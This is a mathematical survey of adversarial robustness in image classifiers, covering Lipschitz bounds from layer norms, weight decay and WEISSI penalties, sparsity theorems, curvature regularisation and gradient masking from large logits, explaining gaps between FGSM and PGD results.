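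In a linear classifier, a norm penalty acts directly on the quantity that the attacker exploits. In a deep network, that quantity is the input gradient, which depends on the weights of all the layers together and on which units are active for the given image, so an L1 penalty on each layer does not necessarily make the gradient's $L_1$ norm small. The argument about scale partly carries over. Galloway and colleagues considered ReLU networks of $l$ layers without biases or normalisation. Multiplying every weight in such a network by a positive number $c$ multiplies all the logits by $c^l$ and changes no prediction. As in the linear case, weight decay must therefore work through the loss, but a single angle no longer describes the result.

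Exact results are scarce even for models much simpler than deep networks, such as kernel machines. A kernel machine computes a linear score from transformed inputs, so the score is usually a curved function of the pixels. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes adversarial training against changes to the original input as an open problem for these models and relies on approximations. One of them replaces the curved function with a linear one when the perturbation budget is small.

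## Deep networks: what the mathematical bounds predict

The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on the length of a deep network's input gradient, so penalties on the separate layers can limit the gradient even though it depends on all the layers together. This bound is the main theoretical reason to expect weight penalties to help against iterative attacks as well as single-step ones. However, it is extremely loose, and a network with smaller weights can be much less robust than one with larger weights that classifies the same images.

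### From layer norms to the input gradient

Consider a network with $n$ layers and no biases,

$$g(x)=W_n\,\phi\big(W_{n-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a given image, each hidden unit is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a one for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a zero for each that is off. By the chain rule, the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels form the matrix

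$$J(x)=W_nD_{n-1}W_{n-1}\cdots D_1W_1 .$$

The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, so two matrices applied in turn cannot stretch a vector by more than the product of their spectral norms. Each $D_l$ only keeps or deletes entries, so it cannot lengthen a vector at all. Therefore

$$\lVert J(x)\rVert_2\le\lVert W_n\rVert_2\,\lVert W_{n-1}\rVert_2\cdots\lVert W_1\rVert_2 .$$

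The right-hand side is the same for every image. On the straight line from one image to another, the pattern of on and off units changes only finitely many times, and the network is linear between changes. Summing over these linear pieces shows that the logits change by at most the product of the norms times the length of the line, so the product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) gives a short proof similar to this one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, also states the bound for convolutional layers and for any activation function that never enlarges the difference between two inputs. The relevant matrix for a convolutional layer is the large one that applies the filters at every position, so its norm is not simply the norm of the filter weights.

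An L2 penalty acts on the Frobenius norm $\lVert W\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the product of the layers' Frobenius norms also bounds the gradient, though more loosely. If no weight in an $I\times J$ matrix exceeds $a$ in size, the matrix stretches vectors by at most a factor of $a\sqrt{IJ}$. Layer B in the earlier table, a 100 by 100 matrix with every weight equal to 0.1, reaches this limit of 10. Under the Lion optimiser, weight decay limits the size of each weight and therefore bounds the gradient too, but a wide layer with small weights can still stretch some vectors a great deal.

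### A radius that no attack can beat

Let $m_k(x)=g_c(x)-g_k(x)$ be the gap between the logit of the correct class $c$ and that of another class $k$, and let $L_k$ be a Lipschitz constant of this gap. A change $\delta$ to the image can lower the gap by at most $L_k\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The prediction therefore stays correct as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2< r(x)=\min_{k\ne c}\frac{m_k(x)}{L_k},\qquad L_k\le\lVert w_c-w_k\rVert_2\prod_{l=1}^{n-1}\lVert W_l\rVert_2 ,$$

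where $w_c$ and $w_k$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. Guo and colleagues use a local version, in which $L_k$ has to hold only within some distance $R$ of the image and the guarantee extends no further than $R$.

This argument holds however the attacker found $\delta$. Single-step FGSM, PGD with a thousand steps and gradient-free random search all fail inside the radius. An image whose radius exceeds the budget therefore adds nothing to the attack gap. If a norm penalty pushed the radii of most images above the budget, the gain would hold against every attack. The theorem does not apply outside the radius, where one attack may succeed and another fail.

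Such guarantees are hard to obtain at realistic attack budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ change of up to $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. To guarantee a prediction with a logit gap of 10, the gap's Lipschitz constant would have to be below about 5.7. The $L_\infty$ budget does not allow every $L_2$ change of that size, so bounding the gradient's $L_1$ norm directly can give a less strict condition, as in the linear case.

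### How loose the bound is

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compared the product bound with a lower bound computed from the gradients at real images. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. According to the paper, the lower bound is the better guide to how the network behaves. The product bound is so loose that the radius it guarantees is practically zero, so it cannot certify an ordinary trained network at any useful budget.

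The product of the layers' spectral norms is a tight bound only if each layer's most stretched output points along the direction that the next layer stretches most. It also doesn't account for units that are off. If one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, each layer has spectral norm 10 and the bound for the pair is 100, yet together they never lengthen a vector. Twenty such pairs would have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a bound of $10^{40}$.

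Skip connections loosen the bound further. A residual block adds its input to its layers' output, so the bound for the block is 2 even if the layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, show that $B$ blocks contribute a factor of $2^B$, or 4,096 for twelve blocks. Replacing the sum with a weighted average of input and output removes this factor.

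A loose bound may still rank networks correctly. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, trained small networks to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. A refined bound was about ten times larger than the measured rise in loss under attack, but the two had a correlation of 0.947. This was a favourable setting for the comparison because the networks had the same architecture and differed mainly in the rank of their hidden layers.

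### Moving scale between layers

Weight decay penalises the sum of the layers' squared norms, whereas the bound contains the product of the norms. Liu and colleagues show that the sum can change without changing the network's outputs. Because ReLU satisfies $\phi(ax)=a\,\phi(x)$ for any positive $a$, doubling one layer's weights and halving another's leaves the outputs unchanged, provided that any biases change to match. For example, two layers with Frobenius norms of 4 and 1 have a penalty of 17, but rescaling them to norms of 2 and 2 lowers the penalty to 8 and keeps the function the same.

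To find the lowest penalty for a given function, multiply each layer $l$ by a positive number $\gamma_l$, with all the $\gamma_l$ multiplying to 1. Since an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean,

$$\sum_{l=1}^{n}\gamma_l^2\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\;\ge\; n\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{n}\gamma_l^2\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\Big)^{1/n}=n\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{n}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\Big)^{1/n}.$$

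The two sides are equal when all the rescaled layers have the same norm, so the right-hand side is the minimum penalty. Liu and colleagues derive this minimum with Lagrange multipliers.

Now suppose that one layer's norm doubles. The product of the squared norms quadruples, and the minimised penalty grows by a factor of $4^{1/n}=2^{2/n}$. (The paper's text gives $2^{1/n}$, which is the factor for the norm before squaring.)

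| Layers | Growth in the minimised L2 penalty | Growth in the product of norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 28 | 1.05 | 2 |

In a deep network, then, one layer can double the bound on the gradient while adding very little to the weight-decay penalty. The minimised penalty still rises with the product, so weight decay favours the smaller product when two networks fit the data equally well. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that weight decay is ineffective for deep networks is therefore too strong. But halving the minimised penalty of a 28-layer network requires dividing the product by $2^{14}$, or 16,384, so weight decay only weakly resists growth in the product when that growth improves the fit. This argument assumes that training finds the balanced version of the network.

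The same problem affects any penalty that is a sum over layers and grows as a fixed power of the weights' scale, including L1, group lasso, nuclear norm and spectral norm penalties. With an L1 penalty, doubling the weights in one of ten layers raises the minimised penalty by only 7%. An orthogonality penalty is different because it ties each layer to a fixed scale, so shifting scale from one layer to another increases the penalty.

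Liu and colleagues' alternative is called WEISSI, from "weight-scale-shift invariance":

$$\lambda_e\prod_{l=1}^{n}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\;+\;\lambda_c\sum_{l=1}^{n}\left\lVert\frac{W_l}{\lVert W_l\rVert_F}\right\rVert_1 .$$

Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing another's by the same constant changes neither term. Doubling one layer's norm quadruples the product term, whatever the network's depth. The product term's gradient for a layer equals that of weight decay multiplied by the squared norms of all the other layers, so it is large when the product is large. For very deep networks, where the product is enormous at the start of training, Liu and colleagues penalise its logarithm instead. This loses part of the advantage, because the logarithm's gradient for each layer depends only on that layer's own weights.

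The sparsity term is the sum of the absolute values of each layer's weights after the layer is rescaled to a Frobenius norm of 1. In the earlier table, it equals 10 for layer A, which has 100 nonzero weights, and 100 for layer B, which has 10,000. In most of Liu and colleagues' tests, networks trained with WEISSI were more accurate under both FGSM and PGD than networks trained with weight decay.

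### Sparsity with a falling or a fixed total norm

WEISSI's sparsity term relies on the idea that sparse weights make a network more robust. One theorem supports this, but others suggest that some kinds of sparsity make a network less robust.

The supporting theorem comes from Guo and colleagues. They take a ReLU network and remove each weight in hidden layer $j$ independently with probability $\alpha_j$. The Lipschitz constant of a logit gap near a given image then satisfies, on average over the random removals,

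$$\mathbb{E}[L_k]\le c\,\big(1-\eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1})\big),$$

where $\eta$ increases with every $\alpha_j$. For $L_2$ attacks, $c$ is the product of Frobenius norms before any removal, times $\lVert w_c-w_k\rVert_2$. There is a matching result for $L_\infty$ attacks. Guo and colleagues infer that moderately sparser networks should have larger guaranteed radii when the original network has more weights than it needs.

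However, the guaranteed reduction is tiny. In the proof, $\eta$ is a lower bound on the probability that every unit in the last hidden layer is off, in which case the output does not depend on the image. If 90% of the weights are removed at random, a unit with 300 inputs loses all of them with a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and this would have to happen to every unit in the layer.

A simpler calculation gives a larger reduction. Random removal multiplies the expected squared Frobenius norm of layer $j$ by $1-\alpha_j$, so it multiplies the expected product of norms by at most $\prod_j\sqrt{1-\alpha_j}$. Removing 90% of the weights from each of two hidden layers makes this factor at most one tenth. The result holds only if the surviving weights keep their size. Removing weights also shrinks the logit gaps, so a lower Lipschitz constant does not necessarily mean a larger radius.

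Barsbey and colleagues keep the total norm fixed and ask what happens when a few rows or singular values carry most of it. Engineers often want such concentration, because it allows them to delete whole units or to replace a matrix with a smaller low-rank one. For an $h\times h$ matrix, let $k$ be the number of dominant singular values, $\varepsilon_\sigma$ the share of the singular values' sum that lies outside them, and $\beta_\sigma$ the relative drop from the largest to the $k$-th. Then

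$$\lVert W\rVert_2\le\frac{1-\varepsilon_\sigma}{1-\beta_\sigma}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\lVert W\rVert_F .$$

When fewer singular values dominate, $k$ is smaller and the bound is higher. For example, two 4 by 4 matrices with singular values (½, ½, ½, ½) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 1, because the squares of their singular values add up to 1. But the most the first can scale a vector by is ½, compared with 1 for the second, so concentrating the same norm in one singular value doubles the maximum scaling.

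The formula gives ½ for the first matrix, which is exact, and 2 for the second, which is twice the true value. A higher upper bound would not by itself prove that the stretch had increased. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\varepsilon_\sigma^2}{k}}\;\lVert W\rVert_F\le\lVert W\rVert_2 ,$$

which gives the exact values, ½ and 1, for the two matrices.

For $L_\infty$ attacks, the corresponding norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights, written $\lVert W\rVert_\infty$. It is the most that any one output can change when every input changes by at most 1. The bound is

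$$\lVert W\rVert_\infty\le\frac{1-\varepsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h\,k_r}+h\,\varepsilon_r}{k_\nu}\,\lVert W\rVert_F ,$$

where $k_\nu$ is the number of dominant rows and $k_r$ the number of dominant weights within each row. The quantities $\varepsilon_\nu$ and $\beta_\nu$ describe the row sums as $\varepsilon_\sigma$ and $\beta_\sigma$ described the singular values, and $\varepsilon_r$ is the fraction of a row's $L_2$ norm outside its dominant weights. Fewer dominant rows raise this bound, but fewer dominant weights within each row lower it. Four matrices with the same Frobenius norm illustrate the difference.

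| 4 by 4 matrix with Frobenius norm 1 | Nonzero weights | Sum of absolute weights | Largest stretch | Largest row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ along the diagonal | 4 | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| ¼ everywhere | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One row of ½s | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A single 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal matrix and the matrix with a single nonzero row are equally sparse and have the same L1 norm, but the largest stretch of the single-row matrix is twice that of the diagonal matrix, and its largest row sum is four times as large. WEISSI's sparsity term equals the sum of absolute weights for these matrices. It is lowest for the matrix with a single 1, even though the diagonal matrix's largest stretch is half as large.

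Barsbey and colleagues multiply these layer bounds to bound the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before the last. They include factors for how well the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up, which partly correct the plain product's overestimate. For two classes, logistic loss and an $L_2$ budget of $\delta$, a corollary shows that the loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus the product of $\delta$, the Lipschitz bound and the length of the last layer's weight vector.

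The theorems do not contradict each other, because they assume different changes to the weights.

| | Random removal | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Single weights disappear independently | A few rows or singular values come to dominate |
| Total norm | Falls | Stays fixed |
| Quantity bounded | Average Lipschitz constant of a logit gap near one image | Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last, for all images |
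| Effect on the bound | Falls | Rises |

The effect of removing weights depends mostly on what happens to the total norm. Deleting three of the four ½s from the diagonal matrix leaves its largest stretch at ½ and lowers its Frobenius norm from 1 to ½. Doubling the surviving weight restores the Frobenius norm but raises the stretch to 1. Actual training can fall anywhere between these cases. Retraining after pruning can enlarge the surviving weights, and a group lasso penalty concentrates the weights in fewer rows while also shrinking them. Neither theorem determines whether the concentration or the shrinkage will have the larger effect.

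### Rescaling the output

A lower Lipschitz constant does not always mean a more robust network, because rescaling the logits doesn't change the predictions, as Galloway and colleagues noted. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 1,000 divides both the Lipschitz constant and every logit gap by 1,000, so the guaranteed radius stays the same.

The objection applies to the corollary about loss under attack. As the logits shrink towards zero, the logistic loss approaches $\ln2\approx0.69$ on both clean and attacked images. The difference between the two losses vanishes, but the attacker can still flip the same predictions. Robust accuracy and the ratio of the logit gap to the Lipschitz constant do not have this problem. A norm penalty can make a deep network more robust only if it increases that ratio or changes the function in a way the bound does not capture.

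### When the smallest weights give a fragile network

One way to remove the effect of scale is to require a minimum score on every training example and then look for the smallest weights that achieve it:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,g(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example } i .$$

An L2 penalty favours small weights, and training without a penalty has a similar bias. If a ReLU network learns to classify all its training examples under logistic loss, gradient descent with infinitely small steps turns its weights towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution to the problem of finding the smallest weights that classify every training example with at least a fixed margin. For a linear classifier, the solution gives the decision boundary that is most robust to $L_2$ attacks on the training set.

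Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that a single hidden layer can reverse this. Their introductory example has $d$ inputs with $d$ entries each, where input $x_i$ is $\sqrt d$ in position $i$ and zero elsewhere. Half the inputs belong to each class. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per input, score every input exactly +1 or −1, matching its label. In the robust network, unit $i$ has weights $2x_i/d$ and a bias of −1. In the other, it has weights $x_i/d$ and no bias. With $d=784$, the two compare as follows.

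| | Robust network | Smaller-norm network |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 1,572 | 785 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 2 | 1 |
| Radius guaranteed by the product bound | 0.5 | 1 |
| $L_2$ change needed to flip a prediction | at least 14 | about 1.4 |

The L2 penalty and the product bound both favour the network that is about ten times easier to fool. Moving scale between the layers widens the difference in the networks' sums of squared weights, since it can lower the smaller-norm network's sum to 56 but hardly changes the other's.

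The biases explain the result. In the robust network, they keep every unit except the input's own well below its activation threshold, so a small change affects only one unit. In the smaller-norm network, all the other units sit exactly at the threshold, so a change of length 2.8 can turn on all 392 units of the opposite class. Each changes the score by only about 0.005, but together they move it from 1 to −1.

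FGSM would largely miss this weakness. Most software sets a ReLU unit's slope to zero when its input is exactly zero, so the gradient at $x_i$ involves only one unit. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2, FGSM lowers the score from 1 to 0.993. A random start turns on about half the opposing units, so PGD can follow their gradients and lower the score to about −0.4. Without the random start, extra steps would not help. The case is contrived, since training rarely leaves an input exactly at the point where many units turn on, but it shows that small weights can coexist with a large gap between FGSM and PGD.

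Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers more than this example. Suppose that $m$ training inputs have length $\sqrt d$, that both classes are well represented, and that

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. The inputs are then close to orthogonal. A network exists that an attacker can fool only with changes of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. But every one-hidden-layer ReLU network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width, is vulnerable to changes of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, that length stays constant while the robust network's radius keeps growing. A single direction, $\sum_i y_ix_i$, with its sign set by the label, works against every training input. It depends only on the training data, so an attacker who has the data needs no gradients.

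In simulations with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, a change much shorter than $\sqrt d$ along the same direction flipped the classification of every example at the margin, which included at least 92% of the examples. This held even with more examples than the theorem covers. Widening the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The simulations used random inputs with random labels and continued training until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, which is far from how engineers train image classifiers. The theorem covers only $L_2$ changes to training examples in a network with one hidden layer.

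Later papers study more structured data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) finds that on clustered data, the same preference for small norms helps a ReLU network classify new examples but leaves it non-robust. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies data in which each class consists of several clusters with orthogonal centres. It attributes the fragility to gradient descent averaging the centres of each class, although separate units could detect each centre.

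Small norms can also lead to the most robust solution. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but after $t$ steps the distance has shrunk only in proportion to $1/\ln t$. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The paper also cites Min and Vidal, who proved that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if the networks use a polynomial version of ReLU instead of the usual one.

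In the two-point example, an explicit penalty would help. With the hidden units computing $w_1x+b_1$ and $w_2x+b_2$, the boundary late in training lies at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

Gradient descent changes $w_1$ and $b_1$ by equal amounts, and $w_2$ and $b_2$ by equal and opposite amounts, so $w_1-b_1$ and $w_2+b_2$ never change. For almost every starting point, these two constants keep the numerator away from zero, so the boundary approaches 0 only because the denominator slowly grows. Weak weight decay would shrink both quantities by a fixed fraction at each step, so the boundary would approach 0 exponentially fast. A preference for small weights makes the network more robust on this dataset, but it can make the network fragile on nearly orthogonal inputs.

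## What a difference between single-step and iterative results can mean

Single-step and iterative attacks can give different results for two reasons. The first is curvature. The gradient may be accurate at the original image but turn as the image changes, so one long step follows a direction that soon stops being the best one. The second is gradient masking, where adversarial images exist within the budget but the gradients are misleading throughout, for instance because the computer rounds them to zero. Weight penalties can affect both. If smaller weights reduce curvature, the network may really become harder to attack. If they undo masking, the network's measured robustness falls even though its predictions haven't changed.

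### When the gradient turns within the budget

Suppose an attacker can change two inputs by $a$ and $b$, each by at most 0.2, and that the margin of the correct class is then

$$m(a,b)=0.3-a-5ab .$$

At the original image, the gradient of the margin is $(-1,0)$. Raising the first input lowers the margin, while the second input seems to have no effect. FGSM therefore moves to $(0.2,\,0)$, which leaves a margin of 0.1 and a correct prediction. The gradient there is $(-1,-1)$, a turn of 45 degrees. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient, raises the second input as well and reaches $(0.2,\,0.2)$, where the margin is −0.1. With a 2 in place of the 5, the gradient at the original image is the same but turns by only 22 degrees. The iterative attack then leaves a margin of 0.02, and both attacks fail.

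Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, separate the two effects with a simple bound. For any change $\delta$ within the budget,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x),\qquad \gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big| .$$

The first term is the change in the loss $\ell$ that the gradient at the image predicts, and $\gamma$ is the largest error in that prediction within the budget. The same bound holds for the margin. In the example, each term is 0.2, and they add up to the actual drop of 0.4. With the 2, $\gamma$ is only 0.08. Two more versions of the example show what happens when the gradient at the image shrinks.

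| Margin | Gradient length at the image | $\gamma$ | Margin after FGSM | Margin after the iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3-a-5ab$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| $0.3-a-2ab$ | 1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| $0.3-0.5a-7.5ab$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| $0.3-0.25a-5ab$ | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Researchers often say that weight penalties help because smaller weights give a smoother decision boundary. The table allows a more exact explanation. In this example, the two attacks' effects on the margin differ by $\gamma$, so a penalty can reduce that difference only by making the gradient turn less. A penalty that shrinks the gradient at the image improves the FGSM result, but the gain against an iterative attack disappears if the gradient also turns faster, as in the third row. A smaller gradient can still help against iterative attacks when the turning doesn't slow. In the last row,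 $\gamma$ is the same as in the first, and the smaller gradient is enough to defeat both attacks.

Smoothness alone does not make a network robust. The undefended linear classifier for 3s and 7s had a flat boundary and no gap between its single-step and iterative results, yet its error under FGSM was 99%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated how much curvature helps the attacker if the loss is quadratic near the image. Let $g$ be the length of the loss gradient, $c$ the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, and $\nu$ the largest curvature, meaning the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). The smallest successful change then has an $L_2$ length of at least

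$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right),$$

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With $g=c=1$, the length is close to 1 when $\nu$ is near zero, 0.5 when $\nu$ is 4 and 0.25 when $\nu$ is 24. The gradient at the image is the same in all these cases.

### Measurements of curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, that had standard training on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial images made with DeepFool. They then attacked the network as it was before and after this extra training, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

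| Network | FGSM | 7 steps of PGD | 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between the single-step and 20-step attacks fell from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, also fell sharply. Because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients at points a small but finite distance apart. They attribute the smaller gap to the lower curvature, and note the odd consequence that a simple attack does nearly as well as a complex one against the more robust network.

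To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, they dropped the adversarial images and penalised the turning of the gradient directly. Their regulariser, CURE, adds a multiple of

$$\lVert\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

to the loss, where $z$ is the direction of the FGSM step and $h$ a small distance. At a budget of 8, fine-tuning with CURE raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. The gain is largely real: when Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on two networks from the CURE work, accuracy was only 2.6 and 2.9 points below the reported figures.

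Qin and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and measured $\gamma$ in each. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10, and robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. With four or more, $\gamma$ was around 0.1, and robust accuracy was about 46%. The collapse that can occur in single-step adversarial training is called catastrophic overfitting. They then trained networks with a penalty on both terms of their bound. Whether this method did better than ordinary adversarial training depended on the attack.

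| Attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8 | Adversarial training | Penalty on $\gamma$ and the gradient term |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, 20 steps | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Strong | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Very strong, aimed at each wrong class in turn | 49.8% | 52.8% |

Researchers who used only the weak attack would have chosen the less robust network. Two iterative attacks can also produce different results, so the gap between single-step and iterative results is part of a wider problem. The penalised network later scored 52.84% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 52.81% that Qin and colleagues had reported.

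CURE and the penalty on $\gamma$ can shrink the gradient at the image as well as the curvature, so they do not isolate curvature. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two by dividing the spectral norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. This normalised curvature does not change if the function is multiplied by a constant. They compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, under PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.1. All the networks were about 77% accurate on clean images.

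| Network | Average gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% |
| Smoother activation with weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 38.0% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% |

The second row is the closest to a test of weight decay. Curvature fell by almost three quarters, the gradient norm hardly changed, and robust accuracy rose by half a point. Networks with gradient norms less than half as large had robust accuracy more than 20 points higher, including one trained with a penalty on the input gradient (61.1%). The drop in curvature cannot be attributed to weight decay alone, because the activation function also changed and the standard network had some weight decay too.

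These results are hard to reconcile with the smoothness explanation. According to an approximate bound in the same paper, the loss at a distance of 0.1 can change by up to 28 times what the gradient predicts in the standard network, and by up to 8 times in the one with the smoother activation. This difference should affect PGD. One possible reason it didn't is that the Hessian describes an extremely small neighbourhood of the image. The standard network's activation has a corner almost as sharp as ReLU's, so its second derivatives can be very large in places without the gradient changing much over the whole budget. Measurements over a finite distance, such as $\gamma$, are more relevant to an attack.

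The curvature of the loss also differs from that of the decision boundary, the set of images for which two classes have equal logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10, for example, changes the loss but not the boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary itself, using 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for curvature and 100 for distance. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the clean accuracy. The boundary also stayed close to the image along dozens of perpendicular directions, with the distance growing only slowly from one to the next, so adversarial examples are not isolated points. Paiton and colleagues did not vary the weight penalty, so their measurements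 support a link between flat boundaries and robustness but not the claim that weight penalties flatten boundaries.

Theory gives that claim some support. Srinivas and colleagues prove that a network's normalised curvature is at most a weighted sum of its layers' curvatures. For functions of one variable, each layer's weight is the product of the slopes of the layers before it, so the tenth layer's curvature is multiplied by 512 if every slope is 2, but only by 1 if every slope is 1. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise finds that the bound on curvature is a sum over the layers when no layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. Smaller spectral norms therefore lower an upper bound on curvature. The theory applies to smooth activations, since a ReLU has no finite second derivative at its corner. The bound also contains products of norms, which can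 make it very loose in deep networks.

Galloway and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. They trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 with L2 decay and found that PGD lowered its accuracy only slightly more than FGSM did. The gap between the two attacks was larger in a 32-layer network without this decay setting. However, both networks were adversarially trained, and the smaller one had 0.4% as many weights, so depth may explain the result as well as decay does.

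### Large logits and vanishing gradients

Gradient masking can occur without any curvature in the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla L=-(1-p_y)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ are the logits, $y$ is the correct class and $p_i$ are the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. With two classes, both coefficients have the same size, about $e^{-\Delta}$ for a large logit gap $\Delta$. A gap of 10 gives $4.5\times10^{-5}$. This is small, but FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it works as usual. A gap of 100 gives $4\times10^{-44}$, and the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about $10^{-38}$. If the software rounds the result to zero, the gradient is zero at every pixel, and FGSM returns the original image.

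*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that numerical errors start well before the gap reaches 100. Standard software computes $1-p_y$ by subtracting two numbers close to 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic the result rounds to zero once the gap exceeds about 16.6. The other coefficients stay nonzero up to about 88. The paper is about training, but the same error affects attacks. Between 16.6 and 88, the attacker's gradient still raises the logits of the wrong classes but no longer includes the term that lowers the correct one, so FGSM may change some pixels in the wrong direction. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the lower threshold is only 5.5.

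Weight decay can move a network across these thresholds. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking five layers by a factor of 0.8 multiplies every logit by $0.8^5\approx0.33$ without changing any prediction on clean or attacked images. A logit gap of 100 becomes 33, which raises the coefficient for the wrong class to about $6\times10^{-15}$. The computer can store that number, so FGSM has a gradient to use again. A factor of 0.63 per layer would reduce the gap to 10 and restore the whole gradient.

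Both networks have the same adversarial images, but FGSM finds fewer of them in the original network, which makes it look more robust than it is. An experimenter who compared the two would find lower accuracy under FGSM after the shrinkage and might wrongly conclude that small weights had made the network less robust. Real weight decay also changes the decision boundary, so a measured difference between two trained networks can combine a real gain in robustness with the loss of this false advantage. Tests with the cross-entropy loss may therefore be biased against weight decay.

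Barron and colleagues also provide evidence that weight decay limits the logit gap. They trained a small network on addition modulo 31 with an optimiser similar to Adam. With weight decay and the usual setting of the optimiser's stability constant, the gap between the correct logit and a smooth maximum of the others levelled off at about 18.4. Without decay, the gap passed that level and kept rising. Image classifiers may behave differently, especially if training stops early.

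Vanishing gradients need not produce a gap between FGSM and PGD results, because both attacks follow the same gradients. Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. A version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.7%, so the network looked almost perfectly robust. With a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, accuracy fell to 41.2%. In a separate test on 1,000 images, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD effective.

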